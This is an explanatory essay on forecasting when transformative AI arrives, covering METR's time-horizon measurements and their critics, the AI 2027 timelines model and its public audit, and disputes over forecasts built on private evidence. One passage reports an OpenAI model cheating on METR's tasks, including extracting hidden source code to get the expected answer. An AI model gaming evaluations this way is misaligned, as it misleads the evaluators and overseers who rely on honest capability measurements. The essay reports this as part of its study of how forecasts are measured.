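Ord's advice is a form of deference, because it treats the experts' disagreement as a reason for doubt regardless of what the reader thinks of their arguments. It also avoids a mistake that deferring to a median can lead to. He calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later still. A government that planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

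Ord wants governments to prepare more for AI arriving soon. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a field of research or training students. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect would keep about 80 per cent of its value.

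Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of this but still thought most people should concentrate on short timelines. He argued that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, so each contribution matters more, and that it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. He also thinks AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. He expects work aimed at an early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early. Deferring to other experts does not lengthen his timelines by much, so Ord's appeal to disagreement has little effect on his view.

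Suppose, as a simplification, that a person must choose between work that helps only if AI arrives within five years and work that helps only if it arrives later. Ord gives a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so the first kind of work is the better choice only if it does more than four times as much good when it succeeds. Greenblatt gives about even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and at even odds any advantage is enough. The comparison is rough because the two men are forecasting different events, but a person could share Ord's broad timeline and still follow Greenblatt's advice if she thought that early work did five times as much good.

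Ord acknowledges that early work on AI safety is more valuable because so few people do it, and that this sometimes outweighs the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. For the student considering a six-year doctorate, the decision may depend on how much better it is than what she could do sooner, which no panel has forecast.

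## METR's time horizons: one measurement behind many forecasts

Many forecasters start from a measurement rather than a panel's judgements, and since 2025 that measurement has often been METR's time horizons. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, tests AI models to estimate the length of task each can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR's chart of these horizons rises so steeply that investors and AI researchers study every new point. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets.

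### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. To get these times, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, timed them, and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers used their own estimates.

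Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to show how quickly their success falls off. If *h* is a model's horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steep the curve is. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 per cent. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.86. Its chance is 23 per cent on an eight-hour task and 77 per cent on a half-hour task, and it reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of 24 minutes or less.

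Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95 per cent confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They trusted this rate more than the horizon of any one model, because a set of tasks that happened to be easy for AI would raise every model's horizon together and leave the slope much the same.

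At a model's 50 per cent horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What outsiders can check

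METR publishes its analysis code and the results of the models' attempts. It keeps about 85 per cent of the tasks private, which makes it harder for companies to train models on those tasks. Outsiders can therefore redo the statistics, but they can't run most of the tasks or judge whether the private ones are fair.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, redid METR's statistical analysis for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.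 Their version better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. It substantially changed the estimated horizons of some GPT-4-era models, but they did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

Another outsider, ErnestScribbler (2026), questioned the times people take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* allowed for errors in these times and also counted people's failed attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successful times show. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

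### How much the analysts' choices matter

METR's revisions have changed the results more than once. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and changed or removed some of the old tasks. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. With estimates lower for older models and higher for newer ones, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had not retested the earliest models. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

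In March METR (2026) explained a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow, and correcting this cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR also tried other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a corrected horizon of about 12 hours:

- Counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes *lowered* its horizon to 9 hours. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the model's predicted success on very long ones.
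- Leaving out the public tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.
- Adjusting for errors in the task lengths lowered it to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though METR was very unsure of this figure. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high.

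METR noted that such choices generally leave the horizon inside its published confidence interval, but only because the interval is so wide.

How METR scores cheating can greatly change its estimate of a model's time horizon. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the model's horizon is 11.3 hours. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If those attempts count as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 18 months.

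METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend in AI capabilities. That may well be right, but METR used the trend to interpret the result, so the result is at best a weak test of the trend.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

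### The shortage of long tasks

The evidence is weakest for the newest models. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR added this model to its chart in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A forecaster can't tell from this suite whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

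One of the original study's authors explained the shortage in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. That was enough to estimate a trend across several years, but it left little data for any particular range of task lengths. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models' time horizons fell in 2025. The topics were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

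### From 12 hours to a working month

Forecasters often extend the trend to 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Kwa and colleagues did this in 2025 and got a central estimate of mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to learn enough about a job to be useful.

Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon of 167 hours is 13.9 times longer. That takes log₂ 13.9, or 3.8, doublings. The time this takes depends on the growth rate, the starting point and the success rate a forecaster wants:

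| Starting point | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, all tasks | 11 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| 7 hours 11 minutes, private tasks only | 13 months | 18 months | 29 months |
| About 1 hour 10 minutes, at an 80 per cent success rate | 21 months | 29 months | 46 months |

In the top row, changing the growth rate moves the date from January 2027 to February 2028. As with Cotra's model, a large error in the starting point matters less than the choice of growth rate. But requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 nearly doubles the wait, even if both horizons grow equally fast.

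Both growth rates are defensible. The 89-day doubling time reflects recent progress but comes from few models, while the 196-day doubling time uses more history but includes years when developers built AI differently. The rate also depends on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They thought part of the gap arose because the times given for the easiest SWE-bench tasks were too short.

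Reaching 167 hours would not in itself mean that AGI had arrived. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says many readers misread the 2025 study, which concerned software tasks, as predicting AGI within five years. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the study's main authors, wrote a note on its limits for METR (2026). He pointed out that all the tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long projects involve working with other people, so it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or would need the guidance a manager normally gives.

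### Objections to the tasks and to the 50 per cent bar

Nathan Witkin thinks the measurement shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. In *Against the METR graph*, he objects that the tasks are contrived. A computer scores every answer, no task involves dealing with other autonomous agents, and few have severe penalties for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

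METR had acknowledged most of the differences between its tasks and real work from the start. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using factors such as whether the situation changes while someone is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This suggests messiness delays progress without stopping it, though none of METR's tasks was as messy as an ordinary job.

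METR also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix faults in METR's software as its maintainers did. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee could do in two hours. If an expert who knew the work would take a tenth of the time, a 12-hour horizon would be only 1.2 hours by the expert's standard. If the horizon doubled every four months, AI would reach any given length about 13 months later by the expert's standard than by the new employee's.

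This defence works only if the times are wrong by about the same factor for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that the growth rate could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to check. In a note for METR, Kwa reports a similar worry from a colleague. The times for most of the long tasks are only estimates, so a consistent error in them could create a false acceleration in 2025 or hide a real one.

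The 50 per cent bar is a problem because few employers would accept even odds of success. Toby Ord examined METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an AI were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizon was only a quarter to a sixth of the 50 per cent horizon, so models are less reliable on tasks of moderate length than a constant failure rate would suggest.

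METR accepts that some work needs a success rate of 98 per cent or more. But Kwa estimated that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of faults. If errors made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would appear to have a 99 per cent horizon of zero. Because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at about the same pace, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do so too, but no one has enough data to confirm this.

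METR responded to some of these criticisms in November 2026 with new tests, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where a task needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of those tests useful. This supports Witkin's view that tasks with automatic scoring make AI look more capable than it is, at least for this kind of research work.

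### Many forecasts from one series

A shared measurement gives people who disagree about AI something specific to argue about. Witkin and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, draw opposite conclusions from METR's chart, but both can look up how many tasks it is based on and how long people took to complete them. Outsiders have found weaknesses in specific steps of the calculation and estimated how much each one matters. Nobody can do that with a panel's median forecast, because most of the panellists' reasoning is unwritten.

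Forecasts built on METR's time-horizon chart can look like independent confirmation of one another even though they share a source. The AI Futures Project, which has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, uses time horizons in its timelines model. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper on AI and the software business, extends METR's trend lines to a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that other famous charts of an approaching AI takeoff often rely on the same data, and argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real work.

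Suppose three forecasters extend METR's series in slightly different ways and predict a month-long horizon in March, June and September 2027. The six-month spread measures only how much their methods differ, not how uncertain the date is. If METR's times for all its tasks were four times too long, the true horizons would be two doublings lower. At one doubling every four months, all three dates would be eight months too early, but they would still span six months.

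Forecasters who rely on the series can also still disagree widely. In his note for METR, Kwa pointed out that the AI Futures model can give dates anywhere from 2028 to 2050 for the first fully automated coder, depending on how much each doubling speeds up the next, and that there is little data on this. Two forecasters who both cite METR may therefore disagree mostly because they assume different values for this speed-up, which METR has not measured.

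An independent check on METR's results requires a measure that does not use its task times. Nguyen and Fithian describe the Epoch Capabilities Index as the main alternative. It combines models' scores on many tests without converting them into human working time, so mistakes in METR's timings would not affect it. But its points are harder to interpret than hours, and if AI does better on tests than in ordinary work, both measures will overstate what AI can do.

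## AI 2027: published code and an outside audit

The best-known forecast to use METR's time horizons is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent during 2027. In the scenario, whether AI then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

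The title misled some readers about what the authors expected. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes a footnote from the scenario's front page, in which the authors call 2027 "something like our mode" and put their medians somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and spreads the other 80 per cent thinly over the following decades has a mode of 2027 but still thinks AGI will probably arrive later. One author recalled that it had been too late to rewrite the story with every event a year later.

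AI 2027 came with a timelines model and about 300 lines of code, so outsiders could check the calculation itself. Within three months, one of them had criticized it in detail.

### Two methods and their inputs

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer with 5 per cent of its computing power. They assumed no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply problem.

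Their simpler method extends METR's trend. The AI Futures Project replied to critics of this approach in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". The calculation starts from AI's 80 per cent time horizon in March 2025 and works out how many doublings it would take to reach the horizon a superhuman coder needs. It then allows for AI speeding up AI research along the way. Each run of the simulation draws the uncertain inputs from ranges, and thousands of runs give a distribution of dates.

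| Input | Central value (80 per cent range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | 15 minutes (no range) | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement, after weighing measured rates of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgement |
| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
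| Chance that doublings get faster even without AI's help | 45 per cent for Lifland, 40 for Jurkovic | Judgement |
| Reduction in each doubling time if they do | 10 per cent (no range) | Judgement |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgement, using price trends |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgement |

Only the first input is simply a measurement. Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real work. He raised this 20-fold, to ten years, because METR's tasks lack some difficulties of real projects and the people METR timed were not the very best and did not know the code. Nobody had measured how much difference this made.

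Lifland put more weight on a second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, would separate that AI from a superhuman coder. Lifland's central estimates included 18 months to reach month-long tasks, 3 to handle large codebases and 6 to work without automatic feedback. For the last estimate, he asked a chatbot to multiply several guessed ranges and kept the result because it "seems roughly right".

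Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also used this method. For large codebases and missing feedback they estimated 11 and 18 months. These were the median dates:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

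Jurkovic and FutureSearch used the same method, so the five-year gap between them in the middle row comes from their inputs. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch called the method clever and said it much preferred forecasts like this to ones based on "vibes". But it warned that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor, which is one reason all three final dates are later than the model's.

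A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* distrusted listing gaps because people tend to discover new ones after AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding, though people had once thought that playing chess well would require AGI. Lifland's list does include 5.5 months for anything the forecasters had missed, and FutureSearch allowed nearly 15 months.

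### What happens when each doubling is shorter

The most disputed input in the simpler method was the accelerating curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite when they end, in about December 2028. The limit is always the first doubling time divided by the reduction, so it does not depend on how capable AI is at the start.

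Before any speed-up from AI research, a horizon of 15 minutes grows like this:

| Months after March 2025 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 2 months of work |
| 40 | about 240 years of work |
| 44 | about 9 million years of work |

The simulation stops when AI reaches the required horizon, so it never has to use an infinite one. But the accelerating curve makes the remaining inputs matter much less. Going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes just over 16 doublings, which is about 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each and 37 months on the accelerating curve. Jurkovic's required horizon is less than one-eightieth as long as Lifland's. Using it brings the date forward by 29 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only 8 months if it shrinks.

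The starting point affects the forecast even less. One reader changed the current horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common date in the simulation was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs did not use the accelerating curve. On that curve alone, this 60-billion-fold reduction delays when AI reaches Lifland's ten-year horizon by about eight months.

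The choice of 10 per cent, however, greatly affects the forecast. AI would take 51 months to reach a ten-year horizon if each doubling were 5 per cent shorter than the last, and 28 months if each were 15 per cent shorter. The April model included no uncertainty about the 10 per cent figure, and Lifland and Jurkovic did not explain why they chose it.

### titotal's audit

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model in June 2025, after Lifland had checked a draft for factual errors. The blogger argued that the case for the accelerating curve was weak. METR had found faster growth since 2024, but from few data points, which a single jump to a faster constant rate would explain equally well. Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier for AI than going from one day to two, but titotal suspected the opposite,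 because there are far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

A third argument counted against the conclusion it was meant to support. The authors had suggested that acceleration was more likely because companies now release models sooner after training them. But if companies used to hold models back for longer, older models existed longer before their release dates than recent ones did. Progress was then slower than it looks on a chart of release dates, and part of the recent acceleration may be an illusion. The authors withdrew the argument.

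Even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerated, because AI sped up AI research in every run of the model. Another critic thought this counted the same evidence twice. If AI's help with research had caused the faster growth since 2024, the authors could not also use that growth as evidence that horizons would accelerate without AI's help.

titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it could reproduce the past. It fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly, and it implied that AI research in 2022 had been much slower than in 2025. Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster.

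The code also differed from what the text led readers to expect. Lifland and Jurkovic described fitting a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put human-level performance in 2026, but the simulation instead used a date range entered by each forecaster. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first called this a falsehood, then found the ranges in a table in the text and apologised, but kept the milder criticism that the authors had not made the difference clear.

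The authors also had to guess where the S-shaped curve would level off, because this is hard to infer from its early part. They assumed a top score of about 2, well above the best human level of 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the best fit had AI scores levelling off almost at once, far below human level. The authors replied that this made no sense when known solutions already scored 1. They were probably right about the ceiling, but the exchange confirmed that they had chosen it by judgement rather than derived it from the trend.

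The authors also publicly shared a chart that their simulation had not produced. Scott Alexander presented it as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo cited a new AI model's result as consistent with it. The chart left out METR's two earliest data points, and in its caption each doubling was 15 per cent easier than the last, while the simulation used 10 per cent. After titotal asked about the chart, Lifland compared it with actual runs and agreed that it did not represent them.

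The critique's broadest point was that METR's 11 data points were consistent with very different futures. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and saw little difference in how well they fit. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six different interpretations of the same data had a superhuman coder arriving anywhere from within a year to never. METR's own constant trend would reach Jurkovic's required horizon in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

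### What the authors corrected and what they defended

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied within days and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, under a scheme they had advertised. They published a longer answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025.

The most important mistake was in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder. The authors meant to interpolate only the *extra* speed, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway, that is √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, so research should go 1.87 times as fast. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The same mistake explained the strange result for 2022, because the multiplier eventually falls below 1 as one goes back in time, which would mean that AI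 had slowed research down. Correcting the mistake moved the median about nine months later.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. His comments had led Lifland to change the model in May, most importantly to allow for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. That change alone pushed the simpler method's median 13 months later. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median under this method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The authors said the remaining chance was substantial and that revisions of this size are normal in a young field.

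They kept the accelerating curve, and by December they thought they should have given it more than the original 45 per cent, for two reasons. First, very long tasks depend mainly on planning, noticing mistakes and breaking work into parts. An AI that can do this for a thousand-year project can probably do it for a two-thousand-year one, whereas doubling the length of a one-minute task may require new knowledge. Second, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which it could reach with finite progress only if the doublings got faster.

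The second argument depends on what a time horizon means. The authors, like METR, measure tasks by how long people take, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to do everything people can do. Someone who takes length to mean difficulty will find an infinite horizon absurd, because some tasks will always be too hard. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted in April that METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it outperforms people. An AI could outperform everyone and still fail more often as tasks get longer, which would keep its horizon finite.

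titotal asked what would cause such rapid progress near the end. On the model's central values, AI would go from tasks needing a thousand years of work to tasks needing ten thousand in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI researchers. Companies could not greatly increase their data, computing power or staff in that time.

Even if the growth of horizons must eventually accelerate, the acceleration need not have begun at 15 minutes, and each doubling need not take 10 per cent less time than the last. Lifland partly accepted this in May, when he allowed the acceleration to begin later and treated the 10 per cent figure as uncertain. The authors also found that the accelerating curve fitted the past much better after they corrected the code, but admitted that this was lucky, because they had not tested the fit before publishing.

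### Whether to publish a model built on judgement

The AI 2027 authors argue that people cannot avoid judging how soon AGI might arrive. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A person who ignores AGI because it is speculative has in effect assumed it is far away. Lifland thinks "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone, and that even a flawed model lets readers see where an estimate came from and gives other researchers something to improve.

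titotal had no objection to rough models as an exercise. The complaint was that the authors had attached one to a gripping story and promoted it as serious research, and that people were now making life decisions because of it. titotal advised plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and declined to offer a rival date, expecting it to be just as shaky. A commenter on the EA Forum asked which better model people should use instead. A critic does not need a better model to show that one is unreliable, but people who reject this one still have to decide how likely early AGI is.

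Other critics thought the code gave readers the wrong idea of the evidence. One said that if the authors choose a sensitive curve and then pick the numbers that feel right, they "might as well draw the graph by hand". This critic gave some weight to the intuitions of people with a good forecasting record, but considered them a different kind of evidence from a trend. Someone who accepts the forecast because of the authors' record is deferring to them, even if she believes she is relying on their data. Lifland mostly agreed with the distinction, but said METR's results and RE-Bench gave the model some empirical support. He also said he had tried not to choose numbers to fit his existing beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent.

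A commenter on the EA Forum compared the model to an economics paper, *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which people had used to defend austerity in Europe before someone found an error in its spreadsheet. On this view, a bad model can be worse than none, because it helps people win arguments they would have lost with an unsupported opinion.

A clear warning could have reduced this risk. Lifland had thought it obvious that any AGI forecast relies on intuitive estimates. When a critic suggested saying so prominently, he hesitated because it might lead people outside his community to dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning. A notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" went up in December 2025, eight months after most early visitors had come.

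*The Practical Value of Flawed Models* defends acting on such forecasts while accepting most of titotal's technical criticism. Its author found people who were saving less or delaying having children because of short timelines, and thought these were reasonable hedges that would do no lasting harm if AGI came late. The author thinks a computer science student who leaves university to work on AI safety will probably be fine too, and argues that doing nothing about AI, as most people do, is also a bet.

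These examples support taking early AGI seriously, but they do not show that anyone needs this model. Someone who had other reasons to think AGI had a fair chance of arriving within her lifetime could make the same choices.

The post makes a stronger argument about government policy, where there may be no plan that works for every date. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert. Doing half of each could be worse than either. The choice then depends on the probabilities, so errors in them matter. Suppose one job is useful only if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, and another is equally useful but only if it arrives later. Someone choosing between them should take the first job at the original probability of 55 per cent, but the second at the corrected 30 per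 cent.

One critic proposed keeping the model but no longer choosing single medians. The critic argued that a forecaster with no reason to prefer 40 over 50 for some input should run the calculation with both and report the range of answers. Lifland agreed that nobody can determine the inputs precisely, but still valued the model as a new framework for thinking about the question. The results from three sets of forecasters already did part of what the critic wanted by showing that other people's judgements could move the median by five years.

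Publishing the code clearly made the forecast better, because nobody could have found the interpolation error if only a date had been published. Zvi Mowshowitz joked on his blog that the way to get such a thoughtful critique is to post the wrong answer at length on the internet. But the correction reached far fewer people than the story did, and those who had already acted on the first version may never have heard of it.

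### Grading the first year

AI 2027 also made predictions that could be checked within months. In February 2026 the authors compared 2025 with the scenario and concluded that the progress they could measure had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, the rise to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would move it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

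The 65 per cent figure depends on how the authors combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category first to keep those seven from dominating, and got between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The authors' reason was sensible, but a critic who wanted to make the forecast look better could have defended averaging directly.

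One of the worst results was for the prediction of how much AI would speed up programmers. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the scenario's authors explained that the group had set its starting figure for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published a study that found AI slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, the speed-up was about what the group had assumed for the start of the year, so AI had improved even though the prediction failed. The author thought the grade was arguably too harsh, and a reader added that most of the available evidence was programmers' own impressions.

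The authors also graded their descriptions of events and found most of them on schedule, though they admitted that the leading companies were closer together than the scenario had said. These grades are less reliable because the authors were judging their own wording. For example, the scenario said that companies would "frequently" update their models. One reader took this to mean daily or weekly training on new information and gave the prediction a B or B minus. The statements about whether AI had the right goals were even harder to grade because, as another reader pointed out, nobody can yet measure this.

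This grading could not settle whether AI's rapid rise would begin in 2027. The authors expected that it would still be hard to be highly confident either way at the end of 2026.

### New data and new judgements

By then the authors had replaced the model. The new version, released on 31 December 2025, forecasts when AI will automate coding and how quickly superintelligence will follow. Its coding target is now the "automated coder". According to AI Productivity (2026), a technology website, this is the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The earlier target, a superhuman coder, had to be 30 times faster than the best engineer, so part of any difference between the old and new dates comes from the change in definition.

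The press misreported the change, and in January 2026 the authors published a clarification. The revisions were easy to misread because the 2027 in the title was a mode. A newspaper that compared it with a new median of 2030 would report a three-year delay, even though Lifland's median had been 2030 from the start.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began the scenario and 2028 by the middle of 2025. People close to the project also explained this change differently. Mowshowitz attributed it to events since publication, but Lifland said it resulted in significant part from building the timelines model. If Lifland is right, the date changed mainly because of a more careful calculation rather than news about AI.

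In the first months of 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Productivity reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One cause was METR's new set of tasks, but not all of this new data reflected progress in AI. The new tasks had raised METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by more than half, although the model had not changed. If horizons double every four months, an increase of that size brings a forecast forward by about two and a half months.

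Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one. At the same doubling rate, this brings the forecast date forward by about six months without any new measurement. He may well be right, since nobody has seen such an AI and Lifland's and Jurkovic's first guesses differed by a factor of more than 80. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog argued that ten years must be enough, because a software engineer who works for 40 years may spend only a quarter of that time engineering. This argument supports an upper limit on the requirement but gives no reason to choose one year over three.

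## Forecasts whose evidence is private: a 2019 dispute and the AI companies in 2026

Outsiders could find the mistakes in AI 2027 because its authors had published the code. Other forecasters publish a date but not their reasons. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote a post about an organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. The organisation kept many of its reasons secret because it thought they would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it. She thought he was probably right, and her post described short AI timelines in general as a scam. She did not name the organisation, but one reader guessed that it was MIRI.

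### Who gains from a short timeline

Taylor argued that people who need money for AI have a reason to predict that it will come soon, because a project looks more valuable if it could succeed within a decade. Her example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave the project €1.3 billion, but according to Taylor, many people already considered it a failure by 2013.

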